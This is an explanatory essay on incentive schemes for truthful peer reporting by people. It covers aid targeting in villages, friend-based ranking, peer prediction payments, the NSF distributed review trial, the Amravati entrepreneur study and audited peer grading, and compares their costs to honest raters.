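*Targeting the Poor Using Community Information* (Rai, 2002) analyses aid schemes that use disagreements between neighbours' reports to detect lies. Suppose two neighbours know for certain whether each is rich or poor, and an aid agency asks both about both households. If one claims to be poor and the other says the claimant is rich, one of them is lying, and an audit will show which.

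If a rich villager claims to be poor, an honest neighbour will contradict the claim, and the agency will audit it and punish the lie. The villager does better to tell the truth if the punishment outweighs the aid. The same threat deters a neighbour from calling a poor family rich. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everybody else is honest. Since honest reports never conflict, the agency never has to audit anyone. Without the neighbours' reports, it would have to audit claims at random, and if it checked one claim in ten, the punishment would have to be ten times as large as the aid.

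Two neighbours can defeat this scheme by backing each other's false claims, so that no conflict arises. Rai's remedy is a hard budget, a sum for each community that stays fixed however many people claim. Olckers and Walsh describe a version in which two neighbours who both claim to be poor get half the budget each, while a poor villager whose neighbour is reported as rich gets all of it. With a budget of $100, a poor villager who backs a rich neighbour's false claim loses $50 and the neighbour gains $50, so no bribe can leave both better off. If the agency instead paid $100 to everyone whose neighbour confirmed their claim, the same lie would bring the pair an extra $100 to share.

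The drawback is that a poor family with a poor neighbour gets half as much as one with a rich neighbour. Olckers and Walsh state the reverse, which contradicts their own description. Rai also concludes that neighbours' reports do not help if audits cannot verify them or the government cannot keep to its budget.

### Truth without audits

Bloch and Olckers (2022), in *Friend-Based Ranking*, study a planner who cannot use audits or money and controls only each person's place in a ranking. Each person knows the true order of themselves and their friends, and wants the highest possible place. The planner can get people to truthfully report everything they know if and only if every pair of friends has a friend in common.

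Their 2019 version of the paper explains why a rule may fail to make two friends honest if they have no common friend. Suppose A and B are the two lowest people in the village, and nobody else can compare them. If both say that A is lower, A comes last, and if both say that B is lower, B comes last. Now suppose each claims to be above the other. A must still come last, or A would gain by lying when A is truly lower, and B must come last for the same reason. They cannot both be last, so no rule makes both of them honest.

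When two people have a common friend, that friend supplies a third report on them. The planner ignores anyone who contradicts all the others, so nobody can change the result alone. If only one person can compare two households, that person gains nothing by lying, because their own place depends entirely on other people's reports. If the lie creates a cycle in the comparisons, the planner can work out who is responsible and put that person last.

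A village of 51 households needs only 75 of its 1,275 possible friendships for a full ranking, provided one household knows all the others and the rest form 25 pairs of friends. Bloch and Olckers studied real networks in 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka and 633 Indonesian neighbourhoods. When they kept only friendships between people with a common friend, and only the largest connected part of each network, people could compare 27% of pairs in the average Indian network and 63% in the average Indonesian one.

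The rule protects against a single liar but not against collusion. If the true order of three friends is C, B, A from the top, A and B can both move up by agreeing to report B, A, C.

### The same rules when people make mistakes

Rai's scheme would no longer avoid audits if neighbours made mistakes. If they misjudged one household in ten, one honest claim in ten would lead to an audit, and the agency would find a false report from a neighbour who believed it.

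Under the rule for friends, the planner accepts a comparison if at most one observer disagrees, and otherwise uses an order fixed in advance, such as the order of names on a list. With three observers this is a majority vote, which improves on any one of them. With more observers the rule gets worse. If each of nine observers is right 90% of the time, two or more of them will be wrong about 23% of the time, and the planner will then usually ignore a clear majority in favour of an arbitrary order.

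The rule is harsher on people who are the only ones able to compare two households. If they get the order wrong and create a cycle, the planner treats them as liars and puts them last, so in an aid programme they could lose the aid. In the village of 51 households, 94% of pairs depend on the report of the one household that knows everyone.

In their 2021 article, Bloch and Olckers point out that a conflict proves a lie only if nobody makes mistakes, and they drop the punishment. A person's own report does not affect that person's score, and everyone whose score passes a fixed cutoff receives aid. Disagreement can still hurt the people being ranked. In one of their examples, four people in a consistent order have scores from −1.5 to 1.5, and a cutoff of 1 selects one of them. If three of the four form a cycle, the highest score is only 0.25 and nobody receives aid, so a needy household can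 lose aid because its neighbours are confused about the ranking.

### How large a fine has to be

A simple model shows how much a fine for disagreement would cost honest raters. Two raters compare the same two households, and each independently sees the true order with probability p. An honest rater reports what they saw, and a liar reports the reverse. The organiser cannot check the true order, so both raters pay a fine F whenever their reports differ.

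Two honest raters disagree when exactly one of them is mistaken. If each is right with probability p, this happens with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.9. A liar, who reports the opposite of what they saw, disagrees with an honest rater when both saw the same thing, which has probability 82% at the same p.

Suppose 5% of raters lie and both raters are fined when they disagree. About 90% of pairs consist of two honest raters, who disagree 18% of the time, so these disagreements occur in 16.2% of all pairs. Another 9.5% of pairs match an honest rater with a liar, and disagreements between them occur in 7.8% of all pairs. About two-thirds of all disagreements are therefore between two honest raters, and nearly all the rest are between an honest rater and a liar. As a result, about five in six fines fall on honest raters. If only 1% of raters lie, more than nine in ten disagreements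 are between honest raters.

The fine must make lying unprofitable. A liar's risk of paying exceeds an honest rater's by

$$\big[1 - 2p(1-p)\big] - 2p(1-p) = 1 - 4p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

If a lie is worth G, and raters care only about their average gain, the fine deters it when

$$F \ge \frac{G}{(2p-1)^2}$$

An honest rater then expects to pay 2p(1 − p) times this amount.

| Chance that a rater is right (p) | Two honest raters disagree | Smallest fine that deters | Expected cost to an honest rater |
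|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2% | 1.04G | 0.02G |
| 0.90 | 18% | 1.56G | 0.28G |
| 0.75 | 37.5% | 4G | 1.5G |
| 0.60 | 48% | 25G | 12G |

If a lie would bring $50 in aid, the fine for disagreeing must be $78 to deter raters who are right 90% of the time from lying, and honest raters pay $14 on average. For raters who are right 60% of the time, the fine rises to $1,250 and the average honest payment to $600. No aid programme could collect that from poor villagers, who would be better off refusing to take part. In the Indonesian hamlets, neighbours put 64% of pairs in the same order as a spending survey. If their mistakes were independent, honest raters would pay on average almost six times what a lie would gain.

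The table is also based on a single comparison. Two raters who each rank the same eight households compare 28 pairs. If either rater could gain G by reversing any one pair, the fine must apply to every pair. At p = 0.9, honest raters would disagree on about five pairs, and each would expect to pay nearly 8G in fines.

If the organiser compares each report with the majority of five other raters instead of with one other rater, the expected penalty for an honest rater at p = 0.75 falls from 1.5G to about 0.76G, because the majority is right 90% of the time.

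The assumption that mistakes are independent matters most, because the fine depends on how often honest raters agree. If they agree with probability c, the smallest effective fine is G/(2c − 1), and an honest rater expects to pay (1 − c)G/(2c − 1). In a village where everyone makes the same mistakes, c is 1 and honest raters pay nothing. The scheme then looks perfect, but it fines only a rater who correctly reports something the others get wrong.

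Even when their mistakes are independent, raters can avoid the fine more easily by all listing the households in alphabetical order, because they then never disagree. Honest ranking also avoids the fine if raters make no mistakes, but at p = 0.75, each rater would save an average of 1.5G by joining the alphabetical arrangement.

### Paying for agreement

An organiser can pay raters for agreeing instead of fining them for disagreeing. A bonus creates the same incentives as a fine of the same size, but the organiser bears the cost. This difference is smaller in a contest where the bonus is a higher place, because raising one competitor lowers another.

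The main argument for such rewards is that they make raters careful. A rater who guesses disagrees with an honest rater half the time, compared with 18% for a careful rater at p = 0.9. By the same formula, a fine just large enough to deter a lie worth G makes careful rating worth G/2 more than guessing. This holds only if the other raters are careful too.

Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, proposed a reward for agreement among astronomers. Applications to the European Southern Observatory had doubled in a decade to more than a thousand every six months. Under the proposal, everyone who applies for telescope time must rank a few other applications in the same subfield or drop out of the competition. A version of the Borda count combines the lists, and applicants whose own lists are close to the combined order move up a modest number of places.

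Reviewers are instructed to predict how the community would rank the applications, whatever their own preferences. This makes it clearer what the scheme rewards, and Merrifield and Saari argue that there is no objectively right order to find anyway. But reviewers who follow the instructions must leave out anything they know that the community does not.

Merrifield and Saari score each reviewer's ranking from 0, if it exactly reverses the combined order, to 1, if it matches that order. They simulated 100 applicants, of whom 85% could correctly rank any two applications more than ten places apart, 10% ranked at random, and 5% reversed their lists. The scores separated the three kinds of reviewer fairly well, and removing the worst reviewers improved the final order. The simulated reviewers had no shared errors, so the combined order was always a good guide to the true order.

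### The trial at the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, tried the scheme on proposals submitted to its sensors programme in October 2013. Under the rules in NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, each applicant wrote full reviews of seven proposals from a group of 25 to 40 and ranked them in the order they expected the whole group to choose. The closest match to the group's order moved the applicant's own proposal up two places.

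To calculate the bonus, NSF added up how many places each proposal on the applicant's list was from its position in the group's order. The total was 0 for a perfect match and 24 for the reverse order, and the bonus fell steadily as the total rose. An applicant who ranked the seven proposals at random would have had a total of 16 on average and still risen two-thirds of a place, so careful ranking was worth at most one and a third places more than guessing.

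That is a weak deterrent to sabotage. Suppose a group has 33 proposals with evenly spread scores. An applicant who would otherwise match the group's order moves a close rival from fourth to seventh place on their list. The rival's score falls by 3/42, or about 0.07, while neighbouring proposals are about 0.03 apart. The applicant's bonus shrinks by half a place, but they overtake the rival. The scheme's protection is that applicants don't know who their closest rivals are.

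NSF (2016) reported that the trial attracted 131 projects, more than any of the previous 14 rounds. The unusual rules therefore did not put applicants off. Reviews averaged 375 words, 40% longer than before, which suggests that reviewers made an effort. However, programme directors who read the 35 reviews of five proposals judged them comparable to or somewhat worse than the reviews they usually received.

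Reviewers also did not converge on similar scores. On a five-point scale, the scores for a single proposal had an average standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.44 in earlier years. NSF suggests that the earlier reviewers agreed more because they discussed proposals in panels. The bonus depended on the ranking, not on these scores, so the spread is weak evidence of whether applicants ranked what they believed or what they expected others to say. The trial had no comparison group that reviewed in the same way without a bonus, so it can't show what effect the bonus had.

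Later trials mostly tested the broader idea of having applicants review one another. *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014) reports some correlation between applicants' rankings and the usual committee's grades, with agreement about the weakest proposals. Physics Today's *Distributed peer review passes test for allocating telescope slots* describes a later telescope trial and a 2016 trial at a US agriculture agency, neither of which found significant differences from the standard rankings. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) covers more than 1,000 reviewers of 1,497 proposals for the ALMA telescope. Applicants rated 73% of the comments as helpful. These results support peer review by applicants, but they are not evidence that rewarding consensus improves it.

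### When the consensus is wrong

In peer grading, organisers can reward students with marks for how they grade. Olckers and Walsh list two such schemes as rewards for consensus. CrowdGrader is a homework tool by de Alfaro and Shavlovsky, and PeerRank is a method by Walsh that raises students' grades when they grade others well.

Suppose a course adds up to 10 marks to a student's own grade for good grading, and takes off half a mark for every point between the student's score and the median of the other graders' scores. A student thinks an essay deserves 72 but expects classmates to inflate by 8 points and give it 80. The student would then expect to lose four marks by giving an honest 72 and none by giving 80. If everyone expects inflation, everyone inflates, and the expectation comes true. The same would happen if they expected inflation of 3 points or 20.

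Ranking the essays removes the temptation to inflate grades. But when raters are rewarded for agreement, students may still rank long essays higher because they expect their classmates to prefer them, and astronomers may favour fashionable topics because they expect their colleagues to. Olckers and Walsh point out that a rater who expects the consensus to be biased may bias their own report to match it.

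Even raters who expect no bias have a reason to move their scores towards the average. Suppose essays in a class average 75 with a standard deviation of 10, and each grader's random errors have a standard deviation of 5. A student who thinks an essay is worth 95 has probably overrated it, and should expect classmates to give it 91 on average. A student who wants to match them should therefore report 91. But if the classmates reason in the same way, their scores will average about 88, so the student should report 88. Each further step of this reasoning moves the score a fifth of the remaining way to 75. Few students will take it far, but even one step brings the scores of excellent work closer to the average.

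Merrifield and Saari's greatest concern was that reviewers would not support a long-shot proposal for fear of being out of line, which would push decisions towards "conservative mediocrity". They suggested telling all applicants to support exciting speculative proposals, so that reviewers would expect one another to do so. This might work for a preference the organiser can describe in advance, but it can't help when a reviewer disagrees because of a fact that only they know.

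A reviewer who finds a mistake that the others miss does worst. Suppose four of five graders miss a mistake, as happened in the Hamburg algorithms course, and give the answer 90, while the fifth finds it and gives 40. Under the simplified rule, the four each receive all 10 marks and the fifth receives none. PeerRank also gives more weight to graders with good marks of their own, so the fifth grader would then have less influence on other students' grades. Some students who lose marks this way will learn to give 90 to work they know is wrong. The teacher will then see five matching grades and have no reason to look at the answer.

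NSF's formula penalizes disagreement less. A reviewer who ranks the group's favourite proposal last, but otherwise agrees with the group, loses one of the two possible places. Merrifield and Saari also admit that their scheme gives reviewers no way to point out a fatal flaw, such as that somebody did the same research in 1982. They propose that experts check the successful proposals, which would catch a bad proposal but would not help a good one that the consensus overlooked. Other payment rules are designed to avoid rewarding mere agreement.

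### How far tolerance helps

An organiser can reduce false punishment by ignoring small disagreements. Suppose honest graders have no bias and random errors with a standard deviation of 7 points. The organiser compares each grade with one other grader's grade for the same essay, and fines a student whose grade differs from the other by more than a set margin. The table shows the results for two margins when the fine is just large enough to deter a student who would gain G by taking 15 points off a rival's essay.

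| | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Honest grader pays the fine | 31% | 4% |
| Student who takes off 15 points pays | 70% | 31% |
| Smallest fine that deters | 2.6G | 3.8G |
| Expected cost to an honest grader | 0.81G | 0.16G |

The wider margin catches fewer liars and needs a larger fine, but honest students are much better off. This result assumes that honest students have no bias. A student who is consistently 8 points too generous would be fined about 12% of the time even with the wider margin, although an organiser who has estimated that bias can subtract it first.

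Merrifield and Saari build in tolerance differently. In their simulation, reviewers who score above 0.6 move up the list, those below 0.3 move down, and the rest stay where they are. They suggest moving people by up to ten places out of 100, which is about the uncertainty already in the ranking. A reviewer who ranks at random scores about one-third on average, so the lower limit mostly catches people who reverse their lists, and many careless reviewers lose only the chance to move up. This seems reasonable, since an honest reviewer who has seen something unusual can get the same low score as one who has not read the proposals.

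The 20-point margin does little to deter small lies. A student who takes only 5 points off a rival's essay raises the risk of a fine from 4% to 7%, which adds about 0.1G to the expected fine. If the benefit of a lie is proportional to its size, the student gains G/3, more than the added fine. In the experiments with envelopes and paper, most people who distorted their reports stayed fairly close to the truth.

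## Rewards and audits that allow for honest error

A wide margin for disagreement spares honest raters but lets small lies go unpunished. Organisers can discourage lying in other ways, which treat honest mistakes very differently. Under peer prediction, they pay raters according to how their reports compare with other people's, using a formula under which honest reports earn the most on average. They can also audit some of the reports. An impartial mechanism removes a person's influence over their own outcome, so lying cannot help them directly.

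### Paying for an answer and a forecast

When organisers reward agreement, a rater who expects to be in the minority earns more by hiding their opinion. In 2012 Jens Witkowski and David Parkes proposed the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment rule that removes this incentive by asking each rater for both an opinion and a forecast of other raters' opinions. For example, if an organiser wants to know whether an entrepreneur would make good use of a grant, each rater answers yes or no and predicts what share of the other raters will say yes.

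Asha, Ravi and Meena are three of the raters. Asha's payment has two parts. The first depends on how well her own forecast predicts Meena's answer. For the second, the organiser takes Ravi's forecast, raises it by a fixed amount if Asha said yes or lowers it if she said no, and pays Asha according to how well the adjusted forecast predicts Meena's answer. A forecast y earns 2y − y² if Meena says yes and 1 − y² if she says no. The average payment is highest when the forecast equals the true probability that Meena says yes, and it falls by d² when the forecast is off by d.

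Suppose one entrepreneur in five is good and each rater judges correctly 75% of the time. Asha thinks this entrepreneur is good. Good entrepreneurs are rare and raters make mistakes, so she should expect only a 46% chance that another rater, Meena, will agree. If the organiser paid raters for agreeing, Asha would do better to say the entrepreneur is not good.

Under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, Asha should say yes, because Ravi made his forecast without knowing what she saw. If Ravi thinks the entrepreneur is ordinary, he forecasts a 29% chance that Meena says yes. With Asha's opinion included, the chance is 35%. If the organiser moves forecasts by 10 points, a yes from Asha changes Ravi's forecast to 39%, which is 4 points from the right figure, while a no changes it to 19%, which is 16 points away. If Ravi also thinks the entrepreneur is good, he forecasts 46% and the right figure is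 60%, so a yes again brings the forecast closer.

Asha may still be wrong. If the entrepreneur is ordinary, her yes will earn less on average than a no would have. But she could not have known this, and over many questions she earns most by reporting what she sees.

The rule works because Asha can use her own opinion to help predict Meena's. If Asha alone knows that the entrepreneur is about to lose his shop, that knowledge doesn't help her predict what Meena will say, so the rule gives her no reason to report it. Peer prediction therefore does little about shared errors. Raters can also all say yes and forecast 100%, which earns them nearly the maximum. *Removing Bias and Incentivizing Precision in Peer-grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2024) notes that every scheme of this kind has such uninformative equilibria alongside the honest one.

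### Entrepreneurs in Amravati

In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) tried the rule with 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, in the Indian state of Maharashtra. They grouped the owners with about four near neighbours each, and group members reported visiting one another about 22 times a month. Each owner ranked everyone in the group, including themselves, by how much a $100 grant would raise each person's monthly profits. The owners also ranked one another by income, profits, assets and other characteristics. The researchers then gave grants to a random third of the owners and compared their later profits with those of the owners who received none.

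The rankings predicted returns well. In the version Hussam and colleagues published in 2022, the average grant raised monthly profits by 9.4% of its value, but grants to owners whose group had ranked them in the top third raised monthly profits by 24% to 30%. In the 2020 draft, the returns of the middle and bottom thirds could not be distinguished from zero. Leaving out the owners' rankings of themselves hardly changed the results, so the neighbours' rankings were useful on their own.

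In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs* (2023), Masetto and Ubfal reproduced the main findings and found a coding error that affected one of the main tables but not the overall conclusions. The corrected table makes the neighbours' knowledge look less special. The original researchers had also predicted returns from survey data on each owner and business. Measured by profits, monthly returns were 25.8% for the top third as ranked by the survey data, 24.2% for the top third as ranked by neighbours, and 37.8% for the top third as ranked by both combined. Neighbours' knowledge can therefore replace a long survey or add to one.

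These successes all come from rankings made before anyone mentioned stakes. To test the effect of stakes, Hussam and colleagues used the later rankings of income, profits and assets, and checked them against the owners' own answers in an earlier survey. They told half of the groups that the people ranked highest would receive extra tickets in the grant lottery. In fact, each question was worth only one extra ticket, and everyone already had twenty. The announcement made the rankings 24% to 35% less accurate, as owners favoured themselves, their relatives and their close friends. If stakes reduced the accuracy of the ranking of returns by as much, the researchers estimate that the top third's monthly return would fall from 26% to 17.3%, which is still well above the average.

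Some groups also received payments under the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. Without explaining the formula, the surveyors told owners that people who reported what they truly believed would earn 100 rupees more on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. When grants were at stake and owners reported in private, payment more than doubled the accuracy of their reports about others, which restored nearly all of the accuracy lost because of the stakes. It did not improve their reports about themselves. Having owners show their rankings to the group did not improve accuracy when grants were at stake.

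How much payment improved accuracy is uncertain. The draft measures accuracy by how many percentiles a person's true position rises when their rank rises by one percentile. Payment raised this by 0.14 (standard error 0.07). In a later analysis that pools owners who reported in private and in public, the estimated gain is 0.09 (standard error 0.05), and no gain was found where nothing was at stake. If the later analysis is right, payment discouraged lying but did not change honest errors, which is plausible because a bonus doesn't give people information about what their neighbours own.

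The payments for the ranking of returns came to only 17,000 rupees, or about 40 rupees per recipient, in a programme that gave 450 grants of 6,000 rupees each.

Raters were not told the formula, and explaining it might have made things worse. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that people who received information about a related payment rule reported less truthfully than people who did not. Two members of the Amravati team had earlier compared the unexplained rule with a simple payment based on later outcomes, which surveyors explained in full. Both improved accuracy by about the same amount. An organiser who gives raters an assurance without the formula needs them to trust it, and the assurance has to be true.

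### Rewarding agreement beyond chance

If each rater judges several items, an organiser can set rewards so that raters earn nothing by always giving the same answer. Suppose 80% of the essays in a course deserve a pass. A grader gains a point for agreeing with a classmate on an essay they both graded, and loses a point if their verdict on a second essay matches the classmate's verdict on a third. Two students who always write "pass" gain and lose a point every time, so they earn nothing. Two honest graders who are each right 90% of the time agree on the shared essay 82% of the time and on unrelated essays 62% of the time, so each earns about 0.2 points per essay. Chakraborty and colleagues credit Dasgupta and Ghosh, among others, with rules under which honest grading earns at least as much as any other equilibrium.

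A grader loses a point here for an honest mistake and loses more through unlucky matches on unrelated essays. If the comparisons are independent, an honest grader who is right 90% of the time will finish a round of five essays with zero points or fewer about 35% of the time. Counting agreements is less noisy, but a student who is right 70% of the time still does at least as well as one who is right 90% of the time in about 41% of five-essay rounds. Over forty essays, that share falls to about 6%.

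Simulations of whole courses support this. According to the 2022 paper by Zarkoob and colleagues, Burrell and Schoenebeck found that standard peer-prediction payments did not accurately reflect graders' effort in realistic simulated data. This matters a lot if the payment is part of a student's course mark, because a student who grades well all term can still lose marks through bad luck. It matters less for a small cash bonus, which only has to be right on average for people to respond to it.

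Graders can also get around the correction for chance. *Incentivizing Effort and Precision in Peer Grading* (Chakraborty, Jindal and Nath, 2018) summarises an objection by Gao and co-authors. The proofs that honesty earns the highest reward assume that a grader can learn only one thing about each piece of work, but in a real class a student can read an essay carefully or just look at its length.

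Suppose half the essays are good, careful readers are right 90% of the time, and judging by length is right 60% of the time. Students who all judge by length always agree, and their verdicts vary from essay to essay, so the correction for chance does not detect them. They earn 0.5 points per essay, while careful readers earn 0.32.

### Checking some of the work

Having staff grade some of the essays can encourage careful reading, but they may have to check most of them if the organiser still rewards students for agreeing with each other on the rest. Suppose a student gets the same bonus for matching the staff grade where there is one and a classmate's grade where there isn't, and everyone else judges by length. Switching from judging by length to reading carefully raises the student's rate of matching staff from 60% to 90%, but lowers the rate of matching classmates from 100% to 58%. Even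 if reading takes no effort, the switch earns a larger bonus on average only if staff check more than 58% of the essays.

The organiser could instead pay the full bonus for every unchecked essay, whatever grade the student gave, so students would lose nothing by disagreeing with classmates. If students value the effort of reading an essay at 3% of the bonus, staff would need to check only 10% of the essays to make reading worthwhile. Gao and co-authors conclude that adding peer prediction to a small number of checks can make reports worse.

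Audits are also kinder to honest raters than comparisons with another rater. Suppose raters are right with probability p, staff check each report with probability q, and a rater pays a fine F if staff contradict the report. A liar who reverses what they saw is wrong with probability p, and an honest rater with probability 1 − p. To deter a lie worth G, the fine must be at least

$$F = \frac{G}{q(2p-1)}$$

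and an honest rater expects to pay (1 − p)G/(2p − 1). This cost does not depend on how often staff check, because rarer checks need a proportionately larger fine.

| Chance that a rater is right | Expected cost to an honest rater, compared with another rater | Expected cost to an honest rater, audited by staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.28G | 0.13G |
| 0.75 | 1.5G | 0.5G |
| 0.60 | 12G | 2G |

The Indonesian neighbours put 64% of pairs in the same order as the survey. At that accuracy, an audit would cut an honest rater's expected cost from almost six times what a lie would gain to about 1.3 times, which is still far too much to ask of poor villagers. The fine itself can also be a problem. If staff check one report in ten and raters are right 90% of the time, the fine has to be 12.5 times what a lie would gain.

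The calculation assumes that staff are always right. If they are only as accurate as the raters, and make their mistakes independently, audits penalize honest raters exactly as much as comparisons with another rater do. But even then, audits have an advantage if staff don't share the raters' errors, because staff are likely to agree with a student who finds a flaw that four classmates miss.

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) shows that staff need to check fewer reports if the chance of a check depends on the grade the student reported. In the course where 80% of essays deserve a pass, a lazy student will write "pass" every time. Suppose careful readers are right 90% of the time and the fine for a grade that staff contradict is 50 times the effort of reading. If staff check all grades at the same rate, they have to check 20% of them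 to make reading more attractive than always writing "pass".

If staff check 13% of passes and 3.2% of fails, it isn't worthwhile to always pass or always fail essays, and the total share checked falls to about 10%. Most mistakes by careful, honest students are fails given to essays that deserved a pass. Staff now rarely check fails, so these students' chance of an undeserved fine drops from 2% to 0.5% per essay.

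### Correcting bias and paying for precision

The PEQA mechanism (Peer Evaluation with Quality Assurance), from Chakraborty and colleagues, uses audits to correct reports as well as to reward raters. Each student grades an even number of papers, at least four. Staff have already graded half of these, but students can't tell which. The organiser then works through four steps:

1. The student's average error on the staff-graded papers is the estimate of their bias, and the spread of these errors is the estimate of their reliability.
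2. The organiser subtracts the bias from the student's other grades. Each remaining paper's score is a weighted average of its corrected grades and the class average, with more weight for reliable graders.
3. Students can ask for a regrade. Staff then give the paper its true score.
4. Each student receives a bonus for every paper, based on how much closer the final score is to the true score with their grade included than without it. If nobody asked for a regrade, the rule treats the final score as the true one.

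A student who gives 66 and 58 to papers that deserve 70 and 64 has errors of −4 and −6. The estimated bias is −5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. A 75 from this student on another paper therefore counts as 80. The correction is the same whether the student is strict by nature or wants to hurt rivals, so the organiser doesn't have to judge the motive.

The mechanism also relies on rivalry between students. Students ask for a regrade only when their score is too low, so a careless grader's mistakes can raise a rival's final grade but can't lower it. Students who want their rivals to do badly therefore have a reason to grade precisely. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a student gains nothing from deliberate bias and always benefits from grading more precisely, provided students care at least as much about their own total as about everyone else's combined.

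To guarantee this for any size of bonus, they have to weight grades by the inverse of the standard deviation. Weighting by the inverse of the variance would be more accurate if incentives didn't matter, but it could reward competitive students for grading carelessly.

### Sixty-nine students in a programming course

Chakraborty and colleagues tested PEQA on students in an introductory programming course in India. In one session, 27 students graded one another's quizzes and received the median of their classmates' grades. In another, 42 students used PEQA. Each student graded five classmates' answers in each of three rounds. To imitate grading on a curve, the researchers paid the top quarter of each session 650 rupees, the second quarter 450, the third 250 and the bottom 50.

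| | Median | PEQA |
|---|---|---|
| Average markdown, round 1 | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Average markdown, round 2 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Average markdown, round 3 | 16.6% | 15.8% |
| Wrong final scores, round 3 | 4 of 27 | 1 of 42 |

The markdowns are for questions on which students could request a regrade, and a minus sign means students were slightly generous. Students graded honestly until the last round, when they had no further rounds to worry about, and then took about a sixth off one another's marks. PEQA removed the effect on the final scores but did not discourage the markdowns. This is consistent with the theory, which is only that biased grading brings no advantage.

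The experiment gives little evidence about the bonus for precision. In the median session, the researchers removed all the errors by subtracting each grader's estimated bias from the grades and taking the median again. Weighting graders by reliability did not improve on this. The students worked under supervision on questions with clear right answers, so carelessness was probably rare. A course in which students grade essays at home would be a harder test.

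Honest mistakes do the most damage when staff have graded only a few of the papers that each student has graded. Suppose a student has errors of −5 and +15 on two staff-graded papers because they missed a flaw in one of them. The rule estimates a bias of +5 and a standard deviation of about 14. It then subtracts five points from all the other grades this student assigned and gives them a tenth of the weight that the consistently strict student's grades get. Correcting for a bias estimated from two papers adds half the variance of the student's random errors to the error variance of every corrected grade. With the biases and scatter assumed earlier for the Hamburg algorithms course, where scatter was much larger than bias, this correction would make individual grades about 15% less accurate.

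The mechanism also requires students to treat the staff-graded papers like any others. If each student grades four papers, staff need to grade only three for the whole class, however large it is. But most students would then grade the same papers and could easily identify them by comparing notes. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest adding invented papers with known mistakes, which staff can produce in large numbers with little effort. They also point out that students may mark down only the good papers, and propose measuring each student's bias separately on strong and weak work.

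### Leaving out a person's own report

Impartial mechanisms don't require anyone to judge the raters. Under the rule that Bloch and Olckers proposed in 2021, a person's own report does not count towards their score, and a fixed cutoff determines who receives aid. A rater who makes an honest mistake pays no fine and doesn't lose their place among the recipients, though the selection becomes less accurate.

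The cutoff has to be fixed because a quota would give people a reason to lie again. Suppose three friends compete for one prize. Ana ranks Ben above Carla, Ben ranks Ana above Carla, and Carla ranks Ben above Ana. Ben wins two comparisons, Ana one and Carla none, so Ben gets the prize. If Ana instead ranks Carla above Ben, each of them wins one comparison and Ana has a one-in-three chance of the prize. Her lie leaves her own score unchanged but lowers Ben's, which would not matter to her if the cutoff were fixed.

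The drawback is that the organiser can't know in advance how many people will be selected, and raters' mistakes affect this number too. If nine households rank one another unanimously, their HodgeRank scores run from 0.89 down to −0.89, and a cutoff of 0.4 selects three of them. If raters split three to one on every pair, the scores are half as large and the same cutoff selects only one household. A hamlet whose residents know one another less well would therefore receive less aid, even if it were equally poor. The scores also measure only a household's position within its own hamlet, so a rich hamlet would receive about as much as a poor one.

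Some impartial mechanisms fix the number of winners. Olckers and Walsh list several that partition the group. For example, the organiser can split a village into two random halves and let each half choose recipients from the other. Nobody can then affect their own chances, but each half has to receive a set share of the payments. If four of ten households are very poor and each half receives two payments, the very poor will be evenly divided only 48% of the time. Even perfect rankings would miss one in seven of them on average. Olckers and Walsh conclude from the theoretical literature that a flexible number of prizes is crucial. Mechanisms that must award a fixed number can give a prize to somebody whom nobody nominated.

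### Favours between friends

Bloch and Olckers prove that two people can manipulate their rule by working together. If Ben knows that Carla deserves the prize more than Ana but reports the opposite, Ana's score rises and may pass the cutoff. The lie doesn't hurt Ben's own chances, and Ana can do the same for him. Ben may also lie without expecting a favour in return, because he likes Ana. Most theoretical models ignore this motive because they assume that people care only about their own chances, but owners in Amravati favoured their relatives and friends.

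The Indonesian data could not show how much this matters, because the villagers had ranked one another before anyone announced a payment. On those data, the rule targeted the poor about as well as the village meetings did, but Bloch and Olckers set the cutoff afterwards, so that the rule would select about as many households as the meetings had (1,084 of 3,522). The result shows that the rule loses little of the information in honest rankings. An organiser would have to choose the cutoff beforehand, perhaps from a pilot in similar villages, and keep some money in reserve.

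### Choosing between the schemes

| | Peer prediction | Audits | Impartial rule with a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organiser needs | Several raters per item, and many items per rater if individual payments have to be fair | Staff who can find the right answer for some items | Freedom to vary the number of winners |
| Cost of an honest mistake to the rater | Lower pay on average | A fine or smaller bonus, if staff check the report | None |
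| Errors that most raters share | Raters earn more by repeating them | Staff can discover them | They remain in the result |
| Favouring a friend | Lowers the rater's expected pay | Risks a penalty | Costs nothing |
| Reason to make an effort | Yes, unless raters agree on a shortcut | Yes, if staff check enough reports | None |

Teachers can usually audit peer grades, because staff can regrade an essay and students already expect it. In Amravati, nobody could have checked a report about one owner's return to a grant, since an owner either receives the grant or doesn't, and the researchers could only measure average returns for large groups. Peer prediction suits questions like this, where individual reports can't be checked. An aid programme that can adjust its budget may prefer the impartial rule, especially where the people fined would be too poor to pay.

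Organisers can also combine the approaches, as Olckers and Walsh point out. An impartial rule removes the largest reason to lie, winning the prize oneself, and leaves only favours to friends, so an audit needs a much smaller fine. Suppose aid is worth $50 to a household, and a rater values a friend's aid a quarter as much as their own. If raters are right 75% of the time, adding the impartial rule cuts an honest rater's expected fine from $25 to $6.25. If the organiser replaces the fine with a bonus that raters lose when staff contradict them, honest raters gain money on average.
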